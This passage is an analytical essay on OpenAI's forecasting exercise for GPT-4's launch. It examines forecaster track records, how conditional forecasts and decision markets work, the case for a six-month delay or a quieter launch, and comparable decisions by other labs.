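Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Reporting 90% to look decisive would raise the expected score to 0.50, which is worse.

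After the first year, the Good Judgment Project took roughly the top 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. The best 58 had an average score of 0.25, against 0.37 for everyone else (lower is better). Their advantage grew in the second year, when luck alone would have left them closer to the average. About 70% of superforecasters kept their place in the top group each year. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary participants were about events 100 days away. The project beat IARPA's control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other university teams.

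These results are the best available reason to trust OpenAI's selection method, and researchers still treat superforecasters as the human standard in forecasting. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), for example, compares the predictions of language models with those of the general public and of superforecasters. But OpenAI wrote only that its own recruits had a record in competitions. It did not describe how good that record was or claim that the recruits were superforecasters.

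The tournaments also differed from OpenAI's exercise in ways that could matter. IARPA mostly asked about events that newspapers covered. Participants could look up how often similar events had happened, and they soon learned whether their predictions were right. OpenAI's forecasters had to predict decisions that a few companies would make in private, in response to a kind of product that had hardly existed before.

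### How forecasters have done on AI

Skilled forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the company Hypermind of how well AI would do on two tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH by June 2022, but it scored about 50%.

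Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH the following year, as Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in*, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their predicted range. In 2022 their median MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, did better overall than Hypermind's.

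A larger test was already under way. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers and tried to change each other's minds. GPT-4 finished training midway through it, though the public did not know that. In 2025 the institute checked the predictions that had come due, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On average, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

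| Measure | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, especially the people with forecasting track records. This raises doubts about OpenAI's decision to define expertise by track record alone. Across all the near-term questions, including those unrelated to AI, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

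Open Philanthropy noted that Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance on AI questions. But it added that most of the forecasts in its review came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they may not be a good guide to how well forecasters do now.

More recent forecasts have also needed correcting, sometimes in the other direction. While writing *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2028. By September, when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, it was 2029. He relied partly on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which showed that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every six months. He thought this trend could slow once companies can no longer afford to keep multiplying the computing power they use for training, or speed up once AI does much of the research itself. He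 considered the two about equally likely to come first.

All these forecasts concern what AI can do, but acceleration also depends on how people respond, which may be harder to predict. Kokotajlo's 2021 story correctly foresaw the rise of chatbots, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that his biggest mistake was about propaganda and censorship. He had worked out what would become technically possible and assumed that somebody would promptly do it, which governments and companies mostly didn't. *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that he also expected American restrictions on chip exports to China too late, in mid-2024 rather than late 2022. A forecaster asked how Google or the Chinese government would respond to GPT-4 could similarly overestimate or underestimate how quickly they would act.

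Forecasters who tend to underestimate AI can still compare launch dates correctly. If they put the chance of a rival release 20 points too low for both a March and a September launch, the difference between the two forecasts is still right. The bias matters more if a rival release was almost certain either way. If the true chances were 97% for March and 95% for September, forecasters who thought rivals were much further behind could easily predict a large benefit from delay when there was hardly any.

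### How a conditional forecast works

A forecaster can compare launch dates by making two conditional forecasts, each giving the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

OpenAI wants to know whether a later launch would slow its competitors down. It begins by choosing an outcome that anyone can check: another company releases a model that scores at least as high as GPT-4 on MMLU by 31 March 2024. It then sets out two conditions, a launch in March 2023 and a launch in September 2023, and keeps the deadline the same for both. The forecaster considers how far along the rivals are, how long they need to train and test a model, and how much a launch by OpenAI would spur them on, and gives two answers:

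- If OpenAI launches in March, there is a 55% chance of a rival release by the deadline.
- If OpenAI launches in September, there is a 45% chance.

The difference is 10 percentage points. OpenAI would repeat this with several forecasters and several indicators, and might take the median of the answers.

The fixed deadline is important. If the forecasters had been asked about a rival release within a year of GPT-4's launch, a September launch would have given rivals until September 2024, and the probability might well have been higher than for a March launch. Waiting would then have seemed to cause more acceleration, even if it had delayed rivals' releases.

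### When the difference is not the effect of delay

Even with a fixed deadline, the difference between two conditional forecasts is not necessarily the effect of the delay. A company's reasons for choosing a launch date may be connected to what its rivals are about to do. A forecaster who assumes that OpenAI waited until September will also consider why it waited, and the likely reason affects the forecast.

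Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance rivals are close behind OpenAI. If they are close, the chance of a rival release by the deadline is 80% with a March launch and 70% with a September launch. If they are far behind, it is 30% with a March launch and 20% with a September launch. Delay therefore lowers the chance by 10 percentage points in both cases.

Now suppose OpenAI knows how close its rivals are and is afraid of being overtaken. It launches in March with a probability of 80% if they are close and 20% if they are far behind. The news that it launched in March is then evidence that rivals are close, and raises the probability of this from 50% to 80%:

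(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The correct conditional forecast for March is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. For September, when rivals are probably far behind, it is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. The 40-point gap is four times the real effect of the delay.

The error can also run the other way. Perhaps OpenAI would be more likely to wait if rivals were close, because it wanted to improve GPT-4 before customers could compare it with something else. If it launches in March with a probability of 20% when rivals are close and 80% when they are far behind, the conditional forecasts become 40% for March and 60% for September. Delay now seems to make a rival release more likely, though it still lowers the chance by 10 points whatever the rivals' position. Only if OpenAI chose the date for reasons unconnected with its rivals, for instance by tossing a coin, would the two forecasts show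 the true effect:

| Launch date | OpenAI hurries when rivals are close | OpenAI waits when rivals are close | A coin decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| September | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Apparent effect of delay | −40 points | +20 points | −10 points |

Each of these forecasters correctly answered what will probably happen if we learn that OpenAI waited, but OpenAI needed to know what delaying the launch would cause.

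OpenAI could have closed this gap by telling the forecasters to assume that it would delay for an arbitrary reason and that everything else would stay the same. It could also have shared what it knew about its rivals, since forecasters with the same information would learn nothing new from its choice of date. In the card, OpenAI described the task as predicting how "tweaking" features of the launch might affect the indicators, which sounds like a question about causes. So the forecasters may well have estimated the effect directly, but nobody outside the exercise can be sure without seeing how the questions were worded.

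### Lessons from decision markets

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed and developed from the late 1990s. In such a market, traders might buy a contract that pays $1 if a rival releases a comparable model by the deadline. All trades are refunded if OpenAI does not launch in March, so the contract's price is an estimate of the chance of a rival release given a March launch. A second contract covers a September launch in the same way, and the company compares the two prices.

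Traders earn money by correctly predicting what happens in the cases where their contract counts, so they have good reason to consider why OpenAI chose the date. The blogger Dynomight made this objection in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022). Hanson accepts that such a bias can arise but thinks it is manageable, particularly if the decision-makers have no important information that the traders lack. He has also suggested overriding the market's choice at random in a small share of cases. Forecasters on a panel have an advantage over traders here because a company can ask them for the causal effect, although it can't check whether they gave it.

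Another difficulty is that only the forecasts for the chosen launch date can be scored. The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs when every forecast is scored, but OpenAI launched in March, so the September forecasts never will be. A forecaster who expected this could give them less thought with little risk to their score.

The incentives can get worse if forecasters believe that the company will act on their answers. For example, a forecaster who earns a bonus for accuracy, and who knows a lot about the March scenario but almost nothing about September, would do best if OpenAI launched in March. They could make this more likely by claiming that a delay would achieve nothing. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) shows that such incentives are hard to avoid when the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

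*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder, 2011) offers a solution. The decision-maker must leave every option some chance of being chosen at random, and must weight the score more heavily when an unlikely option is chosen. If an option had a 5% chance, its score would be multiplied by 20. For GPT-4, this would have meant a small risk that a random draw would delay OpenAI's most important product by six months, which OpenAI and Microsoft probably would not have accepted.

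OpenAI did not disclose whether it paid its forecasters for accuracy, and there is no sign that any of them tried to influence the launch. Their competition records can't establish how well they could answer OpenAI's question. A good Brier score shows skill at predicting what will happen, but OpenAI wanted to know how two futures would differ, and it would only see one of them. IARPA later studied this problem in a research programme on counterfactual forecasting, using a computer strategy game because researchers can replay a game with one decision changed.

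### Prediction and advice

OpenAI reported that the forecasters predicted a delayed launch would reduce acceleration, but not that they recommended a delay. Some readers have treated the prediction as a recommendation.

A forecaster could easily predict that a delay would slow rivals slightly and still reject the recommendation to delay. They might think that the public would lose six months of a useful product, that OpenAI would learn less about misuse, or that a less careful company might take the lead. OpenAI would have recorded the same forecast from someone who thought even a slight slowdown was worth almost any sacrifice.

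To turn a prediction into advice, someone has to weigh the benefit of a delay against the losses it would cause. If there is only one bad outcome to consider, a delay is worthwhile when the fall in that outcome's probability, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than those losses. With the 10-point effect from the invented example, the harm would have to be more than 10 times the losses, and with a 2-point effect, more than 50 times. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on the effect sizes, which OpenAI did not publish, and on a judgement about harm, which forecasting tournaments don't train people to make.

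Hanson proposes this division of labour in his plan for government by decision markets, which he sums up as voting on values but betting on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a good outcome, and traders would only predict which policy would achieve it. OpenAI seems to have divided the work similarly, with forecasters estimating the effects and the company deciding how to value them.

In the technical report, OpenAI named its outside red teamers and stated that taking part did not mean endorsing its deployment plans. It did not name the forecasters or include a similar notice for them. Some forecasters may have wanted OpenAI to wait, and others may have been content with a March launch.

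## The case for waiting a further six months

The forecasters predicted that GPT-4 would cause less acceleration if OpenAI launched it six months later. Whether that was a good reason to wait depends on exactly what OpenAI would have delayed and how its rivals would have behaved in the meantime.

### What the six months could mean

OpenAI gave no starting date for the six months. If they began at the actual launch on 14 March 2023, they would have ended in mid-September, about thirteen months after GPT-4 finished training. This is the most natural reading, but the forecasters may have worked from an earlier plan. As a hypothetical example, if they made their predictions in autumn 2022 and OpenAI then planned to launch in January, a further six months would have meant July. By launching in March, OpenAI would have waited a third of that time.

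It is also unclear whether Microsoft would have had to wait. Its Bing chatbot already ran on an early version of GPT-4. If OpenAI had delayed only its own launch, some of the public would still have used GPT-4 through Bing during the delay, and rivals could have studied it there. A delay that covered Bing would have had to begin in February and would have disrupted Microsoft's product.

Delaying the launch and doing safety work reduce different risks. A delay affects rivals because they and their investors don't see the model. OpenAI could therefore have had much of the benefit that the forecasters predicted by waiting until September, even if its staff had done no work in the meantime. Safety work makes the model itself less dangerous, but it affects rivals only if it also postpones the launch.

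A developer can also give some people access while the public waits. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, which outside experts began testing in August 2022. Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on it over several months, according to the Financial Times (2023). For 50 people, that comes to 500 to 2,000 hours, or at most about a year of full-time work for one person. During a further delay, OpenAI could have let in more testers and learned more about the model, though each new tester would have made a leak more likely.

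Eight days after the launch, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a different six-month wait. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

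According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the pause would not have affected systems already on the market, so GPT-4 could have stayed on sale. The delay that the forecasters considered would instead have kept GPT-4 off the market while leaving OpenAI and everyone else free to train something stronger. It also needed only OpenAI's decision (and perhaps Microsoft's consent), whereas the pause needed every leading developer to take part.

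The institute also planned for labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit. OpenAI published no plan for how it would have used a further six months.

Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, summarised the system card's risks for subscribers, including the danger that a race would lead developers to ignore safety, and argued that the card highlighted the need for a pause. The newsletter does not mention the forecasters. Their prediction would have been weak support for a pause, even if it might seem to suit the argument. They had assessed what rivals would do if one company held back one product, so their prediction is little evidence about the effects of stopping everybody's training.

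### From eight months to six

After the launch, OpenAI changed the card's account of its safety work. In the text that readers quoted in March 2023, acceleration risk was one reason OpenAI had spent "eight months" on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. In the later text, the figure is "six months", and a footnote adds that OpenAI began some safety work before then, such as testing earlier checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). The sentence about the forecasters' predictions did not change.

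OpenAI did not explain the change in the revised section, but its launch-day announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, had already mentioned "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4". The simplest explanation is that OpenAI corrected the card to match the announcement.

The six-month and eight-month figures are both defensible. OpenAI started planning the deployment in early August, a little over seven months before the launch, and counting calendar months from August through March gives eight. The six-month figure may cover only the most intensive work on the model's behaviour.

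Neither figure shows how long OpenAI held back a finished product. One reader pointed out at the time that OpenAI could have launched after a year and written that it had spent twelve months testing and improving GPT-4. Another guessed that only the first stage of training, in which the model learned to predict text, had ended in August, and that most of the training with human feedback came afterwards. If so, part of the six months went into making GPT-4 usable, which OpenAI would have had to do anyway. The announcement fits this guess, since OpenAI wrote that the work had made GPT-4 more factual and easier to steer, both of which customers want.

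A bet about AI progress faced the same difficulty. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to stake up to $1,000 against rapid progress. They listed seven milestones, including a score above 80% on every subject in the MMLU test, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably load and empty a dishwasher. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen before 2026. They also offered a version that ran until 2030, at odds of three to one in their favour.

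Someone willing to take the 2030 bet proposed an extra condition: a deliberate or coordinated slowdown by the major labs would void it. After GPT-4 came out, another participant argued that OpenAI had just slowed down deliberately, by evaluating the model for months instead of releasing it, and asked whether one lab was enough. The answer was undecided. OpenAI seemed to have built GPT-4 very fast and then taken some months to test and adjust it, which made it fast and slow together. (Barnett conceded the main bet two days after the launch, and Besiroglu conceded in December.)

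A wait slows the field only relative to an earlier date when the company could have launched, and outsiders didn't know that date for GPT-4, so the condition lacked a baseline. A further six months would have been a much clearer case of delay, because by March OpenAI considered the model fit to release.

### The argument for delay

The case for waiting until September needs four premises:

1. A launch in March would make rivals hurry.
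2. Nothing else would make them hurry just as much before September.
3. The industry would not make up the lost time afterwards.
4. The benefit would be greater than the cost to OpenAI and its users.

The forecasters' prediction that a delay would reduce acceleration is some evidence that rivals would react to GPT-4 and that nothing else would have quite the same effect, since a delay would otherwise do little. It is weaker evidence on whether the industry would catch up later. If the indicators covered one year, the forecasters could have been right about that year even if rivals made up all the lost time in the next. OpenAI does not seem to have asked them whether the benefit outweighed the drawbacks of waiting.

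### Would rivals have hurried?

By March 2023, the companies best placed to match GPT-4 already had plenty of money, staff and computing power. They may have been developing as fast as they could, in which case a launch would have done little to speed them up. A participant in a later forum debate about ChatGPT argued that, although money and talent were flooding into the field, established developers would matter far more than newcomers over a few months and could already afford to go at close to full speed.

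This objection is strong over a few months but weaker over a year or two, because a company that is using all its chips today can buy more if impressed investors give it more money. It also applies only to the speed of research. A developer already training models as fast as it can may plan three months of testing before its next release, then cut that to one month because a competitor has launched. Under OpenAI's definition, that would be acceleration risk even if training went no faster.

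When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it withheld the model's size and training method, so rivals could see what a language model could do but not how to build one like it. That probably made GPT-4 harder to copy, but rivals had just as much reason to try.

### What else would have happened by September?

The main difficulty for the case for delay is that ChatGPT had already been public for over three months and had alarmed OpenAI's rivals, so GPT-4 could only add to a race already under way. The same forum participant had worried in mid-2022 that even a careful AI company's products would speed up the field. After ChatGPT, they thought any further speed-up would be much smaller.

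A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Let the industry's pace be 1 if neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 existed, so that it makes one month of ordinary progress each month. Suppose that ChatGPT raised the pace to 1.2 and that GPT-4 would raise it to 1.3. Holding back GPT-4 for six months then costs the industry

6 × (1.3 − 1.2) = 0.6 months of ordinary progress.

Making that much progress at the faster pace takes 0.6 / 1.3 = 0.46 months, so every later milestone arrives about two weeks later than it would have after a March launch. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.3, and the same delay would have postponed later milestones by 1.4 months, three times as long.

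Supporters of delay can reply that GPT-4 was much better than anything else on the market and might have impressed investors or governments that ChatGPT had not impressed. This is plausible, but it helps their case only if no competitor was going to release a comparable model by September. The forecasters had to judge that from outside, with little information about what competitors were training.

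### How much time would a delay have gained?

Delaying a product by six months may not delay advanced AI by the same amount, and the forum debate was largely about this question. A critic of the AI companies argued that releasing a product early brings transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) forward by at least as many months. An early release attracts investment and talent sooner and raises demand for computing power, and better AI then helps to build more AI. The critic also thought that ChatGPT had changed the field far more than a typical product does.

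The participant who was more sceptical of such effects called this a big leap, because research would have continued if OpenAI had held back ChatGPT, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it arrived. The effect of a delay depends largely on what attracts investment. If money and talent arrive a set time after a field becomes exciting, an earlier start brings everything forward. If investors respond to the quality of the best AI they can see, the date of one product matters little as long as the next is on time. The sceptic guessed that the truth lay somewhere in between.

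The sceptic also doubted that the effect could be larger than the change in the release date, and was probably right. A six-month delay can at most move everything that follows back by six months, and it moves things less if the industry makes any progress while it waits. If the pace before the launch is 1, the same calculation gives these results:

| Increase in pace caused by the launch | Effect of a six-month delay on later milestones |
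|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 months later |
| 25% | 1.2 months later |
| 50% | 2 months later |
| 100% | 3 months later |
| 200% | 4 months later |

Even if the effects of a launch compound, starting them six months later delays their outcome by at most six months. Waiting could gain more time than that only if it stopped something from happening at all, for example if investors lost interest during the wait.

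The sceptic in the debate about ChatGPT assumed that GPT-4 would come out on the same date whenever ChatGPT was released. If investors respond to the best AI they can see, delaying ChatGPT would then achieve little, because GPT-4 would soon overtake it. But delaying GPT-4 would keep the best visible AI at a lower level for the full six months, unless a rival reached GPT-4's level first. The sceptic's argument is therefore a reason to think that GPT-4's release date mattered more than ChatGPT's.

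The industry might also have made up the lost progress after September. OpenAI would have kept training during the wait and could have followed GPT-4 with a stronger model soon afterwards. Two big advances in quick succession might have made rivals try harder than they would have after a March launch. Suppose a March launch raises the industry's pace of progress from 1 to 1.25, and a September launch raises it to 1.35. The delay sets the industry back by 1.5 months of ordinary progress, but the industry then gains an extra 0.1 months of progress each month. It makes up the loss in 15 months, and after that it is further ahead than it would have been without the delay.

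Smaller developers could also use a slowdown to get closer to the leaders. In the race model that OpenAI cited, a close contest is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. The critic in the forum debate accepted this as a drawback of slowing down, but thought it would be much worse to slow down later, when a leak of an advanced system could lead to an engineered pandemic.

The Future of Life Institute argued that a six-month pause would be too short for other countries to catch up, but it gave no evidence for this. It was also thinking of a pause by all the leading developers, whereas OpenAI would have delayed GPT-4 on its own.

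A delay would also have made governments react later. The sceptic counted this against delay, arguing that regulation may depend mainly on how long ago the public became excited about AI, while research continues either way. A quiet six months would most help people who can prepare without public alarm, such as safety researchers, and would be less useful to lawmakers, who may need to see GPT-4 before they believe there is something to prepare for.

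### What a delay would have cost

A six-month delay would have left users with GPT-3.5 until September. OpenAI compared the models on 5,214 prompts from its users, and human raters preferred GPT-4's answers to those of GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of them, and to those of another version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 61.1%. GPT-4 was clearly better, but for a large minority of requests users would have lost nothing by waiting.

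The older model was also less safe in some ways, and a delay would have kept people using it for another six months. On a test designed to provoke language models into toxic statements, GPT-3.5 produced toxic text 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 0.73%.

During a delay, OpenAI would have learned less from public use, and such learning is the main purpose of iterative deployment. It had reduced GPT-4's false statements partly by training it on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue. Most of the prompts it used to teach GPT-4 which requests to refuse also came from people using its products. Testers can't easily supply data on this scale. But ChatGPT would have stayed available and kept producing such data, so OpenAI would have lost only the lessons specific to GPT-4.

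OpenAI would also have lost revenue by waiting. The loss to society would have been smaller, because some customers would have bought from competitors instead. But those sales would have strengthened the competitors, one of which might have been less careful than OpenAI.

Delaying the launch would have had a safety benefit unrelated to rivals. The Alignment Research Center had not tested the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). OpenAI wrote that the centre would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge whether the released model could copy itself and acquire resources. Six months would probably have been enough time for this work. This is a good argument for waiting, and OpenAI could have accepted it without believing any of the forecasts.

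A delay had real but fairly modest downsides for the public, so someone who highly values extra time before much more powerful AI could favour waiting even to gain two weeks. The weakest part of the case is the premise that nothing else would have spurred rivals as much as the launch. By March 2023, ChatGPT had probably caused much of the acceleration that a delay was supposed to prevent.

### Other models that developers held back

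Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive and a former OpenAI employee, as saying that the company feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time for safety. NDTV reported that he thought a release could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. Anthropic thus waited mainly because of the effect on rivals, which makes this the closest parallel to a further delay of GPT-4.

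OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March, after explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the race by some months but did not prevent it, and Amodei calls the decision "very commercially expensive". He gave this account more than three years later, and he heads a company that benefits from a reputation for caution, but Anthropic's 2023 explanation is consistent with what he says.

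Anthropic had a better chance of gaining time by holding back Claude than OpenAI had with GPT-4 in March 2023, because no popular chatbot had yet started a race. It still gained little, which weakens the case for delaying GPT-4. Holding back a model may not even keep it secret. One forum commenter speculated, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly because somebody had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. A delay does little to calm rivals who already know about the model.

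In April 2026 Anthropic restricted another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. It cited the model's hacking ability as the reason and did not cite the effect on rivals. About two months later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

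Anthropic's restriction of Mythos drew a lot of attention. TPI Media Group described a mixture of alarm and scepticism, and pointed out that awe at Anthropic's technology is good for its business and could make it more attractive to investors if it went public. Competitors learned that such a model was possible even though most of them could not use it. If OpenAI had announced in March 2023 that it was holding back GPT-4 for fear of a race, it might have lost much of the benefit of waiting. There is no clear evidence that Mythos made rivals slow down or hurry. OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, by September.

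That month OpenAI shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Nothing suggests that this changed Anthropic's plans. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's stated reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's behaviour in safety tests, which would have applied even if OpenAI had no rivals. By contrast, OpenAI had already judged GPT-4 ready, and the forecasters' argument for delaying it depended entirely on what other developers would do.

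## The case for a quieter launch

A quieter launch would have inconvenienced GPT-4's users much less than a six-month delay, because they would still have had the model in March and would only have heard less about it. OpenAI described the quieter strategy that its forecasters assessed only by comparing it with the GPT-3 launch. The strategy could have meant adding GPT-4 to the models available to customers, with a short notice and a list of known problems.

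### How publicity could feed a race

Researchers at rival companies follow the field closely and would probably have tried GPT-4 within days, however quietly OpenAI released it. Publicity therefore makes little difference to what they know. It has more effect on people such as executives, board members and investors, few of whom read technical reports but who decide how much money and computing power those researchers get. An executive whose customers are talking about a competitor's chatbot has to explain why the company has nothing similar, and the quickest answer is to launch something. Publicity also reaches engineers in other fields who might move into AI.

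These effects were visible in the months after ChatGPT came out. A New York Times column from early February 2023, reprinted in Khaleej Times, describes a frenzy among investors. Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million, and the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a similar chatbot for March. When the media company BuzzFeed announced that it would use OpenAI's technology to write lists and quizzes, its share price more than doubled. Other executives could see how much investors would reward a connection with AI, even though the announcement taught nobody anything about how to build it.

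A release can also discourage competitors. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability or anyone else did. He argued that this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to find funding. Willison (2026) quotes the email from the court case Musk v. Altman. Investors have little reason to fund a start-up to build something that anyone can download for free.

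This argument applies less well to GPT-4 because OpenAI sold it, so a competitor could still hope to offer something cheaper. A loud launch might have discouraged the weakest developers while encouraging the strongest. The forecasters expected a quieter launch to cause less acceleration, so if they considered deterrence at all, they must have thought it would be outweighed by the encouragement.

### How OpenAI announced GPT-3

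OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in stages, starting with a research paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), on 28 May 2020. OpenAI gave no details of a release at the time, and a spokesperson declined to comment when VentureBeat asked which versions it would make available.

Two weeks later, OpenAI (2020) announced its first commercial product, an interface that let developers send text to GPT-3 and get text back. The company limited access to a private beta because it could not anticipate all the consequences. The announcement listed Reddit and the study app Quizlet among the early users. The national business press covered it the same day, and Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, already described the company's efforts to live up to the hype.

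Most of the excitement came in July, after OpenAI began letting in more testers. They posted stories, guitar tabs and computer code that GPT-3 had written. One web developer used it to lay out web pages from descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon", according to *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, an article in MIT Technology Review. On 19 July, Altman complained that the hype was "way too much" (Tech Brew, 2020).

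OpenAI's Twitter following gives a rough measure of this. The Business of Business (2020) counted 16,000 new followers since the paper came out in May, including 5,000 in the last five days of its count. That is 1,000 a day after the testers' posts began to spread, up from fewer than 250. By September, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

OpenAI was fairly restrained in publicizing GPT-3. It published a paper and a blog post, and its chief executive tried to calm people down. The forecasters' comparison, "quieter than GPT-3", is therefore ambiguous. If it refers to what OpenAI did, the company has little room to be quieter. If it refers to the attention GPT-3 received, OpenAI could control only part of that, because a few hundred enthusiastic testers can publicize a model without the company's help.

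### A quiet launch that did not stay quiet

OpenAI raises a similar difficulty in the card, where it cautions that a quiet strategy can achieve little "when novel accessible capabilities are concerned". It said it had learned this from recent deployments but did not name them. ChatGPT is the most likely example, but OpenAI used the plural and may also have meant DALL-E 2, its image generator, which had been popular with consumers the previous summer.

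ChatGPT was certainly accessible, since anyone could use it for free in a web browser without programming. It was less obviously novel. Rivals at larger technology companies pointed out with some annoyance that the underlying methods were not especially new, but most of the public had never had a conversation with a language model.

OpenAI's executives decided on the launch in mid-November 2022 and gave staff two weeks to prepare. According to the New York Times column, some executives feared that a competitor would upstage OpenAI by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and they also wanted feedback from users. Forbes, which Willison quotes, gives a slightly different account, in which OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on more specialised tools, then changed its mind when those failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion caused a boom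 in AI. In both accounts, events outside the company hastened the launch, and neither suggests that OpenAI kept publicity low to avoid starting a race.

Altman announced ChatGPT on Twitter as an early demo and "very much a research release". Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. Keeping the launch quiet did not make it careful, because a company that tells its safety staff so little gives them less chance to object.

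Some employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told Forbes that nobody there had been particularly enamoured of the chatbot. Their doubts were reasonable, since Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, released a few months earlier, had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days.

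Two months after its launch, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, people with knowledge of the figures told the New York Times. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January. Google declared a "code red" and sped up work on many of its AI products.

Altman then tried to reduce the attention. He called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" in public, and when Brockman tweeted in December that it had reached 2 million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. People familiar with his views said he worried that hype would provoke regulators or make people expect too much of future models. These commercial and political worries gave OpenAI a reason to want less publicity even if it cared nothing about racing. The tweet made no visible difference, as users were by then filling Twitter with screenshots of their conversations.

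### Would a quiet launch of GPT-4 have worked?

ChatGPT shows that a product can cause a frenzy even after a quiet launch. It is much weaker evidence that publicity makes no difference, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had launched it with a big campaign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a striking new product has a 90% chance of causing a frenzy if launched loudly and a 70% chance if launched quietly. A quiet launch would then lower the risk by 20 percentage points, even though most quiet launches would still cause a frenzy. One frenzy after a quiet launch is therefore likely whether the benefit is 20 points or none.

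Publicity also mattered more for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT. People could see what was new about ChatGPT by typing a question. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 said that its difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appears only when a task is complex enough. Many users might not have noticed much change without being told. Microsoft had already offered an early version of GPT-4 in Bing for five weeks without confirming which model it was. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT was therefore a poor guide to how much attention GPT-4 would have received without a campaign.

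On the other hand, people were already waiting for GPT-4. One viral tweet claimed that it would have 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), more than 500 times as many as GPT-3. In an interview with the newsletter StrictlyVC before the launch, which Futurism reported, Altman complained that people seemed to expect an AGI. After such a build-up, newspapers would have covered GPT-4 even if OpenAI had only published a short notice. A quieter launch would have drawn less attention, but still a lot. If the forecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT, they probably overestimated how much a quieter launch would help.

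Limiting access might have achieved more than limiting publicity. The GPT-3 paper and the announcement of the private beta attracted some interest, but the frenzy came when more people could use the model and show others the results. However, a restricted release would have had significant drawbacks for users, and the GPT-3 release suggests that even a modest number of testers can start a frenzy.

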